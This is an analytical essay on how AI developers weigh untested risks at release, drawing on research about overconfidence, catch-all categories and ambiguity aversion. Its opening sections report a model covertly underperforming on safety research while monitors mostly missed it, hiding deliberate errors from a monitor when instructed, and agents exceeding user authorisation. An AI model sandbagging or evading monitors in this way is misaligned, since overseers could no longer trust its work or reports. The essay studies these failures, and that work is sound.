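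On November 4, two months after the release, OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* that Astra sometimes did worse work on safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10% of the graded items when OpenAI presented the work as safety research and about 16% when OpenAI presented it as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work, and OpenAI thought an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks.

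OpenAI had acknowledged part of this gap. Its tests had shown that Astra could hide deliberate errors from a monitor when told to, and OpenAI had conceded that it probably could not detect such behaviour reliably. It had apparently not foreseen that Astra would do poor work on safety research without being told to. The previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had shown essentially no difference between the two kinds of task.

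A test for this would have been fairly small. A developer needs about 490 independent graded items of each kind to have an 80% chance of detecting a drop from 16% to 10% at the usual 5% significance level. So D was probably low. But before the release, nobody had much reason to pick this test out of the many that OpenAI could have run. The harm is also hard to estimate, because it consists of safety research that turned out worse than it should have, possibly without anyone noticing.

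Holding back a public release would not have prevented every recent problem. The models that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested at OpenAI. That same month, OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) described failures in a model built for long tasks. The company's existing pre-deployment tests had missed these failures, and it discovered the gap only when a limited group of staff used the model. It paused access, built new tests from what it had seen, added monitoring that follows a task from start to finish, and then restored limited access.

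Of these cases, GPT-4o is the clearest example of when to test before release, because OpenAI knew about the danger and someone could have tested for it in a reasonable time. OpenAI had openly said that it could not yet measure contact between one user's agents in Astra, but that contact is not among the problems described here.

### Measured failures and untested areas

In September 2026, OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its task and authorisation, or for how it reported its work to users, according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns*. Jain described a trade-off between keeping a model within its limits and stopping it from giving up when a task gets difficult. GPT-6.1 Astra was less prone to giving up than earlier models.

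OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier that month without measuring the contact between agents in Codex. That gap also concerned agents going beyond what users had asked of them. OpenAI went ahead despite the gap, but it stopped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because of poor results.

The comparison is suggestive, but the two cases differ in important ways. Staff who have watched a model fail know that it has a problem, whereas an untested area only might contain one. Delaying GPT-6.1 Astra also had a smaller downside, because customers could keep using GPT-6 Astra and missed only the improvements. It is a mistake for a developer to treat the untested danger as zero, but it is reasonable to give it less weight than a confirmed failure.

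Other public delays fit the same pattern, with some exceptions. OpenAI delayed Astra in August because high scores and expert assessments gave evidence of danger, not because a test was missing. On November 30, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. TechTrenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* described this as a hold on some newer models until the classifiers that detect misuse improve, which suggests Anthropic was responding to a weakness it knew about.

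Anthropic also delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and Amodei said no specific incident or concern had prompted the delay. But Anthropic was not holding back a release or waiting for a missing test. OpenAI's 2019 decision to initially withhold the full GPT-2 model is a better exception. The company feared malicious uses it had not observed, and released the model nine months later, after seeing no strong evidence of misuse.

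These cases can't show how often developers delay a release to test a gap, because unannounced delays leave no public record. If a manager moved a launch by ten days to run a missing test, outsiders would see only the launch. Developers may well hold releases for missing tests more often than the public cases suggest. Even announced delays are hard to check. TechTrenches pointed out that nobody outside Anthropic had seen the original November date for its training run or would see the day training began. The newsletter still believed Anthropic had moved something, because the company had mentioned a delay of more than a month in its share prospectus, where a false statement carries legal risk.

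### The argument for learning from use

An OpenAI employee who posts under the name roon answered Brundage by calling iterative deployment "a massive success". Roon argued that if AI has become too dangerous to scale much further, developers will have learned this through iterative deployment. Brundage replied that he had no regrets if the term just meant getting some real-world experience, but that it had given "license to sloppiness". Both think developers learn things from real-world use that they don't learn from tests, but they disagree about whether iterative deployment has also become an excuse.

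OpenAI has some evidence for its side. *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reports that people often misused OpenAI's models in different ways from those the company had feared most. For example, OpenAI had worried a great deal about disinformation campaigns, but it also found people producing spam for dubious medical products. Deployment also exposed limits in the existing evaluations, and OpenAI began building new ones. Waiting would not have helped much with these problems, because a developer can't test for dangers it hasn't thought of.

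But developers can learn from use without releasing a model to the public. OpenAI found the failures of its long-running model while only some of its own staff had access. Such a small trial keeps H low and can still reveal surprises, although it will miss rare problems and those that arise only among other kinds of users. When OpenAI took the system down, roon saw the company's willingness to slow its own research as a good sign. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Some Alignment Problems*, thought the approach could work if developers used each failure to find the underlying problem. He warned that a developer is "sitting on a time bomb" if it only patches each new symptom.

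Delay also has drawbacks. Users, who may include defenders trying to fix security flaws, go without a better model, and careful companies may fall behind careless ones. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" because the leading American developers are usually within a few months of each other, and their lead over Chinese models is seldom longer than six to 12 months. Six weeks is about 12% to 23% of a lead that long. Investors seemed less worried, since Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day he announced the delay. That is weak evidence about D, because index funds also had to buy the shares that day.

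OpenAI released o3-pro, GPT-5.2 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro without separate safety results, and no serious problem has been publicly traced to the missing tests. This is weak evidence about rare dangers, because if each release had carried an independent 5% chance of a serious problem, there would still have been an 86% chance that all three went well. Harm can also go unnoticed for months, as it did with the hacking incident that Anthropic discovered seven months late.

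The standards of mature industries may take too long to develop. In *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency*, Karnofsky (2024) argued that a mature understanding of AI risk could easily take decades. He recommended that companies adopt rough safety practices early and keep revising them, much as they do with their products. His argument is about safety practices, so it does not by itself justify releasing a model with a flaw the developer could have tested for. He also suggested that critics focus less on how rigorous the early practices are and more on whether companies list their key open questions and eventually resolve them. A developer that releases a model with an acknowledged gap could meet that standard by running the missing test soon afterwards and publishing the result, but not by repeating the same caveat at the next launch.

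## Whether people give too little weight to what they know is missing

Whichever of the four views a developer takes, someone has to judge how likely an untested danger is to be real. Psychologists have studied judgments like this since the 1970s, mostly with trivia questions, car faults and medical cases. Their experiments suggest that people tend to judge from the evidence in front of them and give too little weight to what is missing, sometimes even when they know it is missing.

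Many of these studies measure overconfidence, which is a person's average stated confidence minus the share of their answers that are correct. Someone who is 80% sure of each of ten answers and gets six right is overconfident by 20 percentage points.

### Listing what one doesn't know

The most direct evidence comes from three experiments by Walters, Fernbach and colleagues in *Known Unknowns* (2017). Earlier researchers had mostly blamed overconfidence on people looking for evidence that supports their favoured answer and giving it too much weight. Walters and colleagues proposed that people also neglect the evidence they lack. They use "unknown" to mean missing information that would change a person's confidence if they had it. This information could count for or against the person's answer, so thinking about it should make them less sure without pushing them towards a different answer.

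In the first experiment, 134 students at the University of Colorado answered two-choice questions, such as whether Andrew Jackson or Franklin Pierce was president first, and stated their confidence from 50% to 100%. For three of the questions, they also typed every reason that made them more or less confident. They later rated each reason on a seven-point scale for how much it concerned something they knew or didn't know.

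On those three questions the students were 67.4% confident on average and right 62.2% of the time, so they were overconfident by 5.2 points. Each extra point towards "unknown" was associated with 3.1 points less confidence and 3.8 points less overconfidence. Two coders also rated how strongly each student's reasons favoured the chosen answer. Those ratings explained only 2% of the variation in confidence between students, and adding the ratings of unknowns raised the figure to 15%. But feeling unsure may have led students to list unknowns, so this experiment can't show which caused which.

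The second experiment, with 254 people at the University of California, Los Angeles, addressed this by telling some participants what to think about. Everyone answered eight questions with four options each, and two people drawn at random could win up to $212 for accuracy. Before stating their confidence, one group wrote down two missing facts that would help them choose. A second group used an older technique, "consider the alternative", and wrote down two reasons why an answer they had rejected might be right. A third group did neither.

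The third experiment used 250 members of an online survey panel, whose average age was 49. Everyone answered ten questions without a prompt and then ten more with one of the two prompts.

| Experiment and prompt | Confidence | Correct | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second: no prompt | 61.1% | 37.6% | 23.5 points |
| Second: list unknowns | 56.8% | 41.3% | 15.5 points |
| Second: consider the alternative | 61.4% | 44.2% | 17.2 points |
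| Third: before listing unknowns | 67.8% | 62.3% | 5.5 points |
| Third: while listing unknowns | 62.8% | 62.0% | 0.8 points |
| Third: before considering the alternative | 68.0% | 63.5% | 4.5 points |
| Third: while considering the alternative | 66.0% | 62.6% | 3.4 points |

In the second experiment, nearly half of the eight-point fall in overconfidence came from a higher share of correct answers, and that increase could easily be due to chance. The third experiment gives clearer evidence, because accuracy barely changed and almost all of the reduction came from lower confidence.

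A prompt that made everyone less confident would worsen judgments that were already sound, so Walters and colleagues separated the four topics in which people were overconfident, such as the calories in food, from the five in which they weren't. In the overconfident topics, prompting people to list unknowns cut overconfidence from 15.3 points to 6.8. In the others, people were already underconfident by 2.6 points, and the prompt raised this only to 3.9. The researchers had sorted the topics using answers from the other half of the sample, so regression to the mean alone doesn't explain the improvement. However, the difference in the prompt's effect between the two groups of topics fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.063), so a selective effect is plausible but not established.

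According to the paper's abstract, listing unknowns is more effective than considering the alternative. This was true of confidence in the third experiment, but the two prompts did not differ significantly in their effect on overconfidence in either experiment. Another weakness is that everybody in the third experiment answered the unprompted questions first, so practice or fatigue might explain part of the fall.

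In the second experiment, considering the alternative raised the share of correct answers from 37.6% to 44.2%, presumably because some people found a good reason to switch, but there was no such gain in the third. Walters and colleagues suggest that using both prompts may work better than using either alone. People deciding on a release could first suppose that the model is above a capability threshold and ask how the tests could have missed it, then list the missing facts that would settle the question. METR did something like the first step when it argued that Claude Opus 4 might have reasons to hide its abilities.

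### Unknowns that a prompt can't reach

A prompt can only bring to mind what a person can recognise as relevant. In an example from Walters and colleagues, an intelligence analyst judging whether Iraq had nuclear weapons knows that a bomb needs enriched uranium but may not have thought to ask whether Iraq had any. They call this a retrievable unknown, because a prompt could bring it to mind. For someone who doesn't know that uranium matters, it is an unretrievable unknown, and a prompt wouldn't help until they had learned about uranium.

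So the value of the exercise depends on who takes part. An engineer who knows that extra attempts raise test scores might, if asked, notice that the GPT-6 Astra card has no separate biology results for Astra Pro. An executive who doesn't know this could list many unknowns without mentioning the missing results. The contact between agents in Codex was probably an unretrievable unknown until staff saw it.

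The prompt is also hard to apply to somebody else, since a person trying to persuade a colleague can't tell what the colleague could recall. Walters and colleagues think arguing for a concrete alternative may work better in that case.

The newer research does not settle whether specific unknowns lower confidence more than general ones. System cards contain both kinds. OpenAI's admission about the contact in Codex is specific, while its later caveat about reliability is general and could appear in any system card. Older research on catch-all categories suggests that people give general statements like this too little weight.

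### "All other problems"

*Fault Trees* (Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein, 1978) studied how people use a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong with a system into branches. The diagram in the study showed why a car might fail to start. The full version had branches for the battery, the starting system, the ignition, the fuel system, other engine problems, vandalism and "all other problems". Experienced mechanics imagined 100 cars that wouldn't start and divided them among the branches.

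Other mechanics saw a version with three of the main branches removed. They should have moved all the cases from the missing branches into "all other problems", but that category grew by only about half that amount. People who weren't mechanics did much worse.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the missing branches account for 40 cases in 100 and "all other problems" for 6. People who don't see the missing branches should raise "all other problems" to 46. If they raise it by only 20 instead of 40, they assign the other 20 cases to the branches they can see. Similarly, someone who reads about three tested dangers and a line saying "other risks not assessed" may attribute too much of the total risk to the tested dangers.

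Tversky and Koehler, in *Support Theory* (1994), developed a general account of such results. They assume that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so that two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has a certain support, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. If exactly one of A and B is true, the judged probability of A is

P(A) = s(A) ÷ (s(A) + s(B)),

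where s stands for support. A general description gets at most as much support as its parts get when people consider them separately. "Homicide", for example, usually gets less than "homicide by an acquaintance" and "homicide by a stranger" added together. Naming the parts can remind people of possibilities they had overlooked, or make familiar ones more prominent.

To apply this to a release, suppose that managers ask which area a serious incident would come from if one happened. The tested dangers have a support of 4, and three untested areas have 2 each. If the report names all three untested areas, their combined share is 6 ÷ 10, or 60%. If the report groups them under "other risks not assessed" and the managers discount that line by half, its support is 3 and the share falls to 3 ÷ 7, or 43%, even though the model is the same.

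The discount may also grow when one danger is prominent. Koehler, Brenner and Tversky (1997), in *The Enhancement Effect in Probability Judgment*, found that the more evidence people see for a named possibility, the less they think through the others. Their model multiplies the support of the catch-all by a factor w = 1 − b × s(A), where b is a positive constant. In the example, the tested dangers have a support of 4, so b = 0.125 gives the factor of one half. If alarming hacking results raise that support to 6, the factor falls to a quarter, and the untested areas get 1.5 ÷ 7.5, or 20%. Managers who didn't discount the untested areas would still give them 50%. By this reasoning, the strong evidence about Astra's hacking ability may have made its untested areas seem less important than they were.

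Doctors show the same tendency. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half estimated the chances of gastroenteritis, ectopic pregnancy and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50%. The other half saw three further diagnoses, including appendicitis. They gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69%, although together these covered the same possibilities as the first group's "none of the above". The average estimate for gastroenteritis was 31% with the short list and 16% with the long one.

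Naming possibilities also affected a decision. Redelmeier and colleagues asked 148 medical students about a woman with lupus who had a fever and a headache, using two versions of the case. Both versions gave the same facts about the patient and stated that many diagnoses were possible. When sinusitis was the only example, 20% of the students recommended a brain scan, compared with 32% when the text also named four other conditions, such as an infection inside the skull. Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a release decision, since ordering a scan is much like running one more test.

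### How naming dangers can inflate estimates

The same researchers asked 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv about a 67-year-old man who had just had a heart attack. Each physician judged the probability of only one of four outcomes, which ranged from dying in hospital to living more than ten years. The average estimates were 14%, 26%, 55% and 69%, which add up to 164%. Each was higher than the frequency in published studies. Listing a possibility separately can therefore lead people to overestimate it.

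People may take the question as a hint that the outcome is likely. But these physicians knew that colleagues were judging other outcomes, so this is less likely to be the whole explanation. In a real release meeting, treating the question as a hint might well be justified, because an engineer who writes down a gap usually has some reason to worry about it. The managers should therefore raise their estimate a little.

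The number of possibilities on a list also affects how likely people judge each one to be. Fox and Clemen, in *Subjective probability assessment in decision analysis* (2005), argue that people start by giving each possibility the same probability and then adjust too little for what they know. Leading experts in decision analysis also did this, though knowing more about the subject reduced the effect. *Interior Additivity and Subjective Probability Assessment of Continuous Variables* uses a simple model in which the final judgment is a weighted average of the equal probability and the person's own assessment.

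Suppose that a manager thinks 30% of the risk is in untested areas, but gives 30% weight to the equal split.

| How the report lists the dangers | Equal split gives untested areas | Manager's judgment |
|---|---|---|
| Ten tested dangers, one line for everything untested | 9.1% | 23.7% |
| Three tested dangers, one line for everything untested | 25.0% | 28.5% |
| Three tested dangers, five named untested areas | 62.5% | 39.8% |

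Without writing anything false, a developer could make its gaps look small by dividing the tested dangers into many rows, and a critic could make them look large by dividing the gaps instead. Asking for a range instead of a single figure doesn't solve the problem, because *Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports the same bias when people without special training give upper and lower limits.

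It is less clear how much this influences decisions. In *Revisiting Partition Priming in judgment under uncertainty*, Ding and Feldman repeated four studies from 2003 with 603 Americans. In those studies, some people judge the probability that Sunday will be hotter than every other day next week, which suggests two possibilities. Others judge the probability that the hottest day will be Sunday, which suggests seven. The wording again changed the estimates in most of the scenarios, but by less than in the original studies. In the one study about a decision, the wording had originally raised the share of people who took a bet from 11% to 23%, but Ding and Feldman found no consistent support for this effect. The brain-scan result shows that naming possibilities can change a decision, but it comes from a single case and a fairly small sample.

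### Impressive results from weak tests

Information can also be missing about how far to trust a result. Tversky (1992), in *Decision Under Conflict*, summarises work with Dale Griffin that separates the strength of evidence from its weight. Strength is how extreme the evidence is, such as how warmly a letter recommends a candidate, and weight is how reliable it is, such as how credible the letter's writer is. Griffin and Tversky found that people focus too much on strength, so they are overconfident when strong evidence has little weight and underconfident when weak evidence has a lot.

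Suppose a coin lands on one side 60% of the time, and both sides are equally likely to be the favoured one. Each head multiplies the odds that heads is the favoured side by 0.6 ÷ 0.4, or 1.5, and each tail divides them by 1.5. Three heads in three tosses give odds of 1.5 × 1.5 × 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, a probability of 77%. Ten heads in 17 tosses give the same probability, because there are again three more heads than tails. The first result looks far more convincing because every toss came up heads.

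A unanimous answer in a small staff survey, like three heads in a row from a coin, looks decisive but is weak evidence. Apollo Research avoided overrating this kind of result when it declined to treat Astra's very low rate of falsified labels as substantial evidence. Managers who see only that rate in a summary would find it harder to be as cautious.

People can also make the opposite mistake. A slight rise in bad behaviour across the tens of thousands of coding tasks that OpenAI replayed might deserve more attention than a dramatic failure in a handful of runs, but would probably get less.

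### When people know the data are cut off

In the fault-tree study, nobody told the mechanics that branches were missing. With an acknowledged gap, somebody has already noticed what is missing. Research on censored samples, in which people see values only up to a limit, is closer to this situation.

Suppose a shop stocks 100 units a day, and demand on four days is 80, 90, 120 and 150, an average of 110. The shop sells 80, 90, 100 and 100, an average of 92.5. A manager who knows that stock ran out on two days should estimate average demand well above 92.5. Feiler, Tong and Larrick, in *Biased Judgment in Censored Environments* (2013), found that people in such situations rely too heavily on the numbers they observe.

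Feiler (2012), in *Managerial Decision Making in Censored Environments*, reports seven studies of this bias, covering demand for goods, risk and the abilities of employees. The bias occurs "even with full awareness of the presence of censorship" and gets worse when more of the observations are cut off, when the underlying quantity varies more and when the cutoff keeps changing. Tong, Feiler and Larrick (2018), in *A Behavioral Remedy for the Censorship Bias*, developed a simple technique meant to reduce the bias in managers' estimates of demand.

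A saturated safety test cuts off the data in a similar way. If three successive models score 85%, 100% and 100%, the last two look equally able, but the third may be far ahead of the second. A developer may write that the test is saturated and still treat the flat scores as a sign that progress has slowed. The limit also moves whenever the developer replaces an old test with a harder one, and a moving limit made people's estimates worse in Feiler's studies. This is an analogy, since nobody has run the experiment with AI test scores, but it gives a reason to doubt that writing down a gap is enough to make people allow for it.

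### Whether experts do better

Mechanics allowed for missing branches better than other people did, but still not enough. More recent evidence on experts is also mixed. The Behavioural Insights Team, a behavioural science consultancy, reviewed studies of calibration, or how well confidence matches accuracy. It cites a 2023 review that found experts were often too certain, especially in studies that defined expertise by job titles or credentials instead of tested knowledge.

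Feedback seems to make a large difference to calibration. In one study in the review, nine physicians estimated the chance of pneumonia in more than 1,500 cases. When they were 80% sure, they were right only about 20% of the time. American weather forecasters, who find out within hours whether it rained, are almost perfectly calibrated. People who approve AI releases are closer to the physicians, because they make few such decisions, severe harm is rare, and a mistake can stay hidden for months.

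Training can reduce overconfidence. In a forecasting tournament that the Behavioural Insights Team describes, an hour of instruction halved overconfidence, and the effect lasted into the following year. In a 2024 study of intelligence analysts, training improved the estimates of overconfident analysts but made underconfident ones even less confident on some tasks. A developer would therefore need to know whether its reviewers are overconfident or underconfident before training them. Neither study tested the prompt to list unknowns, and independent replications of the research on that prompt are hard to find.

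### What might change at a release meeting

Suppose the managers who approve a release receive a test summary that ends with "other risks not assessed". Replacing that line with the actual gaps, such as contact between one user's agents, chemical weapons and the Pro version's biology results, should raise their estimate of the untested risk. This is an improvement if they had been giving that risk too little weight, but they may overreact if the list is padded with remote dangers. They could check by making the estimate twice, once with the gaps grouped together and once with each listed separately. If the two estimates differ widely, neither is very reliable.

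Even a small drop in confidence could change whether managers add a safeguard. In the earlier example, a $40 million safeguard was worth adding if the probability of the danger was above 4%. Managers who are 98% sure that the danger is absent put that probability at 2%, so they would leave the safeguard off. If listing unknowns lowered their confidence by five points, as it did in the third experiment, they would put the probability at 7% and add the safeguard.

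But those five points came from people who were about 68% sure of a choice between two answers. According to Walters and colleagues, thinking about unknowns moves people's confidence towards an even split, which is 50% when there are two answers. For a danger with a true probability of 2%, moving towards 50% could be a serious overcorrection. The experiments don't show how large the effect is when people start out almost certain. The prompt can also make people less cautious. Managers who were fairly sure in August that Astra had reached the Critical level might have become less sure after listing what they didn't know about its performance against hardened targets.

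The participants were also very unlike the people who approve releases. Most were students or survey panellists who answered trivia questions alone and had nothing to gain from a particular answer. Managers at an AI company discuss a decision together, know far more about the subject, and work for a company that earns money from a release. A prompt may help someone who has forgotten a gap, but it will do little for someone who remembers it and would rather not think about it. No published experiment has tested the prompt on a group deciding whether to release an AI model.

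The other open question is timing. Walters and colleagues had people write down what they didn't know immediately before stating their confidence. At OpenAI, a limitation noted in a Safeguards Report goes through the Safety Advisory Group before the chief executive decides, and it can lose detail on the way. People reading about products often fail to adjust for missing facts, an effect called omission neglect, and executives reading a summary may do the same. A developer could easily test for this by asking everyone at the meeting to write down the known gaps from memory just before they decide.

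## Why missing knowledge counts more in a comparison

In experiments with simple bets, many people pay noticeably less for a bet when they don't know the odds, so people don't always give missing knowledge too little weight. The difference in price usually grows when a bet with known odds is offered beside it. If managers at AI companies react the same way, how much a known gap in a model's safety testing bothers them will depend partly on which other model they compare it with.

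### Ellsberg's two urns

In 1961 the economist Daniel Ellsberg described two urns of 100 balls each. The known urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. The unknown urn also contains red and black balls, but the player isn't told how many of each. The player bets on a colour, draws one ball without looking, and wins a prize if the colour matches. Most people prefer the known urn whether they bet on red or black. This preference for known odds over unknown ones is called ambiguity aversion.

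No single set of probabilities can justify both choices. A player who prefers the known urn for red because it offers a better chance must think the chance of drawing red from the unknown urn is below 50%. By the same reasoning, the player must think the chance of drawing black from it is below 50% too. But every ball is red or black, so the two chances must add up to 100%. Someone who suspected that the unknown urn was mostly black should choose the known urn for red and the unknown urn for black. A player who tosses a coin to decide which colour to bet on has exactly a 50% chance of winning with the unknown urn, whatever it contains.

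Theorists disagree about whether ambiguity aversion is a mistake. *Preference and Belief* (Heath and Tversky, 1991) notes that Ellsberg defended it as reasonable, while Howard Raiffa showed that it leads to incoherent choices. The paper also points out that people who choose the known urn need not think they are more likely to win with it. They may just dislike betting on the other one. Similarly, a manager who turns down an untested model may not think that the danger is likely.

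### Betting on what one knows

People don't always avoid unknown odds. Heath and Tversky proposed the competence hypothesis, which holds that people would rather bet on subjects they feel they know well than on ones they feel ignorant about, even when they think the chances are equal.

They tested this with 23 students who considered themselves strong in either politics or football and weak in the other. The students predicted election results and football games and stated how sure they were. The students then ranked sets of three bets with the same stated chance of winning: a prediction in their strong subject, a prediction in their weak subject, and a draw from a box of numbered chips. On average they liked their strong subject best, then the chips, then their weak subject. The odds were vague in both subjects and exact for the chips, so a dislike of vague odds can't explain why they ranked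 their strong subject above the chips.

Preferring the strong subject lowered the students' chances of winning. Bets on it would have won 60% of the time, compared with 69% for the chips and 64% for the weak subject, because the students were most overconfident about the subject they knew best. Staff who built a model could make the same mistake. Because they know the model well, they may feel comfortable with an untested area and accept a gap they would object to in another company's model.

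In another experiment, 68 students priced bets that paid $15 if a statement was true. Some bet that the distance between New York and San Francisco was more than 2,500 miles, and others that it was less. One side has to win, so the average price for the two sides should be $7.50 however little anyone knows about the distance. Their prices averaged $7.12 for familiar subjects like this one and $5.96 for unfamiliar ones, such as the distance between Beijing and Bangkok.

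Heath and Tversky explain these results by credit and blame. An expert can take credit for winning a bet and can often blame a loss on bad luck. Someone who bets in ignorance gets little credit for winning and looks foolish after losing. They think people's willingness to bet depends on how much they know compared with what can be known. They offered 184 people a choice between betting on whether a randomly chosen stock would rise or fall tomorrow and betting on whether it had risen or fallen yesterday. Nobody could look up either answer, though yesterday's was already in the newspaper, and 67% preferred to bet on tomorrow.

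A model already has an untested ability or doesn't, and a test could help to show which. Whether a criminal will try to use the ability depends more on chance. Fox, Goedde-Menke and Tannenbaum (2021), in *Ambiguity Aversion and Epistemic Uncertainty*, found that ambiguity-averse people particularly dislike betting on facts that are knowable but that they don't know. Such a bet can become more attractive if its outcome also depends partly on chance. If the same is true of release decisions, managers will be more uneasy about a test nobody ran than about equally large uncertainty over who will misuse the model.

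### Pricing one bet or two

Fox and Tversky (1995) argued in *Ambiguity Aversion and Comparative Ignorance* that people feel ignorant mainly when they make comparisons. Under their comparative ignorance hypothesis, people avoid unknown odds when they can compare them with something better known, or compare themselves with someone better informed. When people judge an uncertain bet on its own, they mostly estimate how likely they are to win and pay little attention to how vague the estimate is.

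Their best-known experiment used two bags of 100 poker chips, one with 50 red and 50 black chips and the other with an unknown mix of the two colors. The 141 Stanford undergraduates who took part stated the most they would pay for a ticket that could win $100. *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Phenomenon* (Arlo-Costa and Helzner, 2005) reports the average prices.

| Who set the price | Known odds | Unknown odds | Difference |
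|---|---|---|---|
| People who priced both tickets | $24.34 | $14.85 | $9.49 |
| Separate groups who each priced one ticket | $17.94 | $18.42 | −$0.48 |

People who saw only the unknown bag knew they didn't know its contents, but they paid about as much as people who saw only the known bag. Seeing both bags raised the price for the known bag by $6.40 and lowered the price for the unknown bag by $3.57, so most of the added difference came from the higher price for the known bag.

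Dolan and Jones (2002) report in *Explaining attitudes towards ambiguity* that a second study with real money gave similar results. A third study used a bag of 30 balls, with 10 white and the rest red and blue in unknown proportions. It also supported the hypothesis, most clearly for bets with a better chance of winning.

Fox and Tversky also used bets about cities instead of bags and urns. *Experimental Evidence Of Source Preference Home Bias Explained By Familiarity Not Ambiguity* (2023) describes how students at Berkeley chose between bets on the temperature in San Francisco, which is nearby, and in Istanbul. They preferred a San Francisco bet with a less than even chance of winning to an Istanbul bet with a better than even chance, so they accepted worse odds to bet on a place they knew.

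To show the effect of better-informed rivals, Fox and colleagues cite a 2002 experiment by Clare Chow and Rakesh Sarin in which people bet on which of two apples contained more seeds. People paid more for the bet when nobody had cut the apples open than when someone else had already counted the seeds, though the bettors didn't know the answer in either case. Chen notes in *Is Ambiguity Aversion a Preference* that other people usually know the odds in Ellsberg-type experiments too, and that it is sensible to avoid betting against someone who knows more. When Chen removed this difference in information but kept the odds unknown, participants preferred the ambiguous bet.

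*Psychological sources of ambiguity avoidance* (Curley, Yates and Abrams, 1986), cited by Heath and Tversky, found that people avoid an urn with unknown contents more when they expect others to see the contents afterwards.

### Which parts survived later tests

Chow and Sarin (2001), in *Comparative Ignorance and the Ellsberg Paradox*, again found a larger price difference when people judged both bets together. But some difference remained when people judged each bet alone, so Chow and Sarin called its complete disappearance a fragile result.

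Arlo-Costa and Helzner found that people priced known odds much higher than unknown odds even without comparing them. They asked 97 students at Carnegie Mellon University to price a ticket that could win $55, and each student's first question concerned only one bag. In one pair of groups, the average price was $15.33 for known odds and $5.42 for unknown odds. In another pair, it was $13.65 and $6.40. Both differences were proportionally larger than the one Fox and Tversky had found when people priced both tickets. Arlo-Costa and Helzner concluded that people care about vagueness itself, as Ellsberg had thought. They assigned whole classes to the groups, so differences between classes may explain part of the result, but the average price was higher for known odds in both pairs.

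Fox and Tversky had already allowed that someone who sees only the unknown urn may imagine a 50–50 urn next to it. Craig Fox and Martin Weber argued in 2002 that aversion to a single bet therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the hypothesis. They may be right, but this makes the hypothesis hard to refute, because an experimenter can explain away any aversion by assuming an unseen comparison. Fox and Weber also made a prediction that is easier to check. They said familiarity should matter more for later bets in a questionnaire than for the first, because people judge the first bet alone and later ones by comparison. By that reasoning, Arlo-Costa and Helzner's students were judging their first bet alone, and they still disliked the unknown odds.

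Dolan and Jones found no support for comparative ignorance among 93 people who valued bets with chances of winning that ranged from very low to very high. Each person played one of the bets for up to £10. However, *Ambiguity in Individual Choice and Market Environments* reported support for comparative ignorance in an experimental market where people traded assets.

Güney and Newell (2019), in *An exploratory investigation of the impact of evaluation context on ambiguity aversion*, repeated the comparison online with hypothetical bets. When 354 people stated buying prices, the price difference between bets with known and unknown odds was smaller for people who judged one bet alone, but this result narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.051). The evidence was weaker when another 363 people stated selling prices (p = 0.129). Güney and Newell split each sample into seven conditions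 of about 50 people, so they could easily have missed a moderate effect.

They also showed some participants three more bets whose odds were more exact than the unknown bet's but vaguer than the known bet's. This narrowed the difference between what people paid for the known and unknown bets, almost entirely because they paid less for the known one. Filler bets that didn't fall between the two in this way also narrowed the difference. Their results and the prices in Fox and Tversky's experiment both suggest that context affects the value people put on known odds more than the value they put on unknown odds.

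The largest replication is Yiu (2022), a preregistered study of 804 Americans that repeated Curley, Yates and Abrams's 1986 work on why people avoid unknown odds. It found that people avoid ambiguity, partly because of expected regret and other people's opinions. It did not repeat Fox and Tversky's pricing experiment, and a replication of that experiment of similar size is hard to find.

Comparison probably increases people's aversion to ambiguity, but by how much is uncertain. The claim that people judging one bet alone show no aversion has not held up. How competent people feel doesn't fully explain the aversion either, since Klein, Cerully and colleagues (2010) report three experiments in which competence and ambiguity had separate effects.

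Nobody has tested a model completely, so a release decision most resembles a choice between two bets with vague odds. Kramer and Budescu (1999), in *Modeling Ellsberg's Paradox in Vague-Vague Cases*, studied such choices using 107 students and 63 pairs of urns. Ellsberg's pattern was as common when both urns had vague odds, one more precise than the other, as when one urn had exact odds. A gap in a new model's testing could therefore stand out even if its predecessor's tests were also incomplete.

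### One model and two comparisons

A hypothetical developer is about to release a model, M, and has tests for seven of the ten dangers on its list. It estimates the yearly chance of a severe incident at 0.9% from the tested dangers and 0.6% from the three untested ones, for a total of 1.5%. It will release M if the total is below 1.8%.

Comparative ignorance suggests that managers who judge M alone will add little for the gap beyond the 0.6%. If they compare M with a predecessor that was tested for nine of the ten dangers, they will feel ignorant about M, so the gap will bother them more. If they compare it with a rival's model that was tested for only four, M will seem well understood. In the table, the managers act as if they multiplied the untested risk by a weight. The weights are invented, and the correct weight would be 1.

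| Comparison | Weight on untested risk | Risk the managers act on | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.1 | 1.56% | Release |
| Predecessor with nine dangers tested | 1.8 | 1.98% | Hold |
| Rival with four dangers tested | 0.6 | 1.26% | Release |

M and the evidence about it are the same in every row. The last row resembles an argument from marginal risk, but the managers may only have read the rival's system card that morning, without anyone making the argument.

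A comparison can also give managers good reasons to change their minds. If the predecessor had a test for a danger and M doesn't, running that test on M should take less work than inventing one. The missing test might also be a sign that the launch was rushed. And if M will replace the predecessor, the managers should care how much the switch adds to the risk. But none of this justifies weighing the same 0.6% differently just because another model is better or worse understood.

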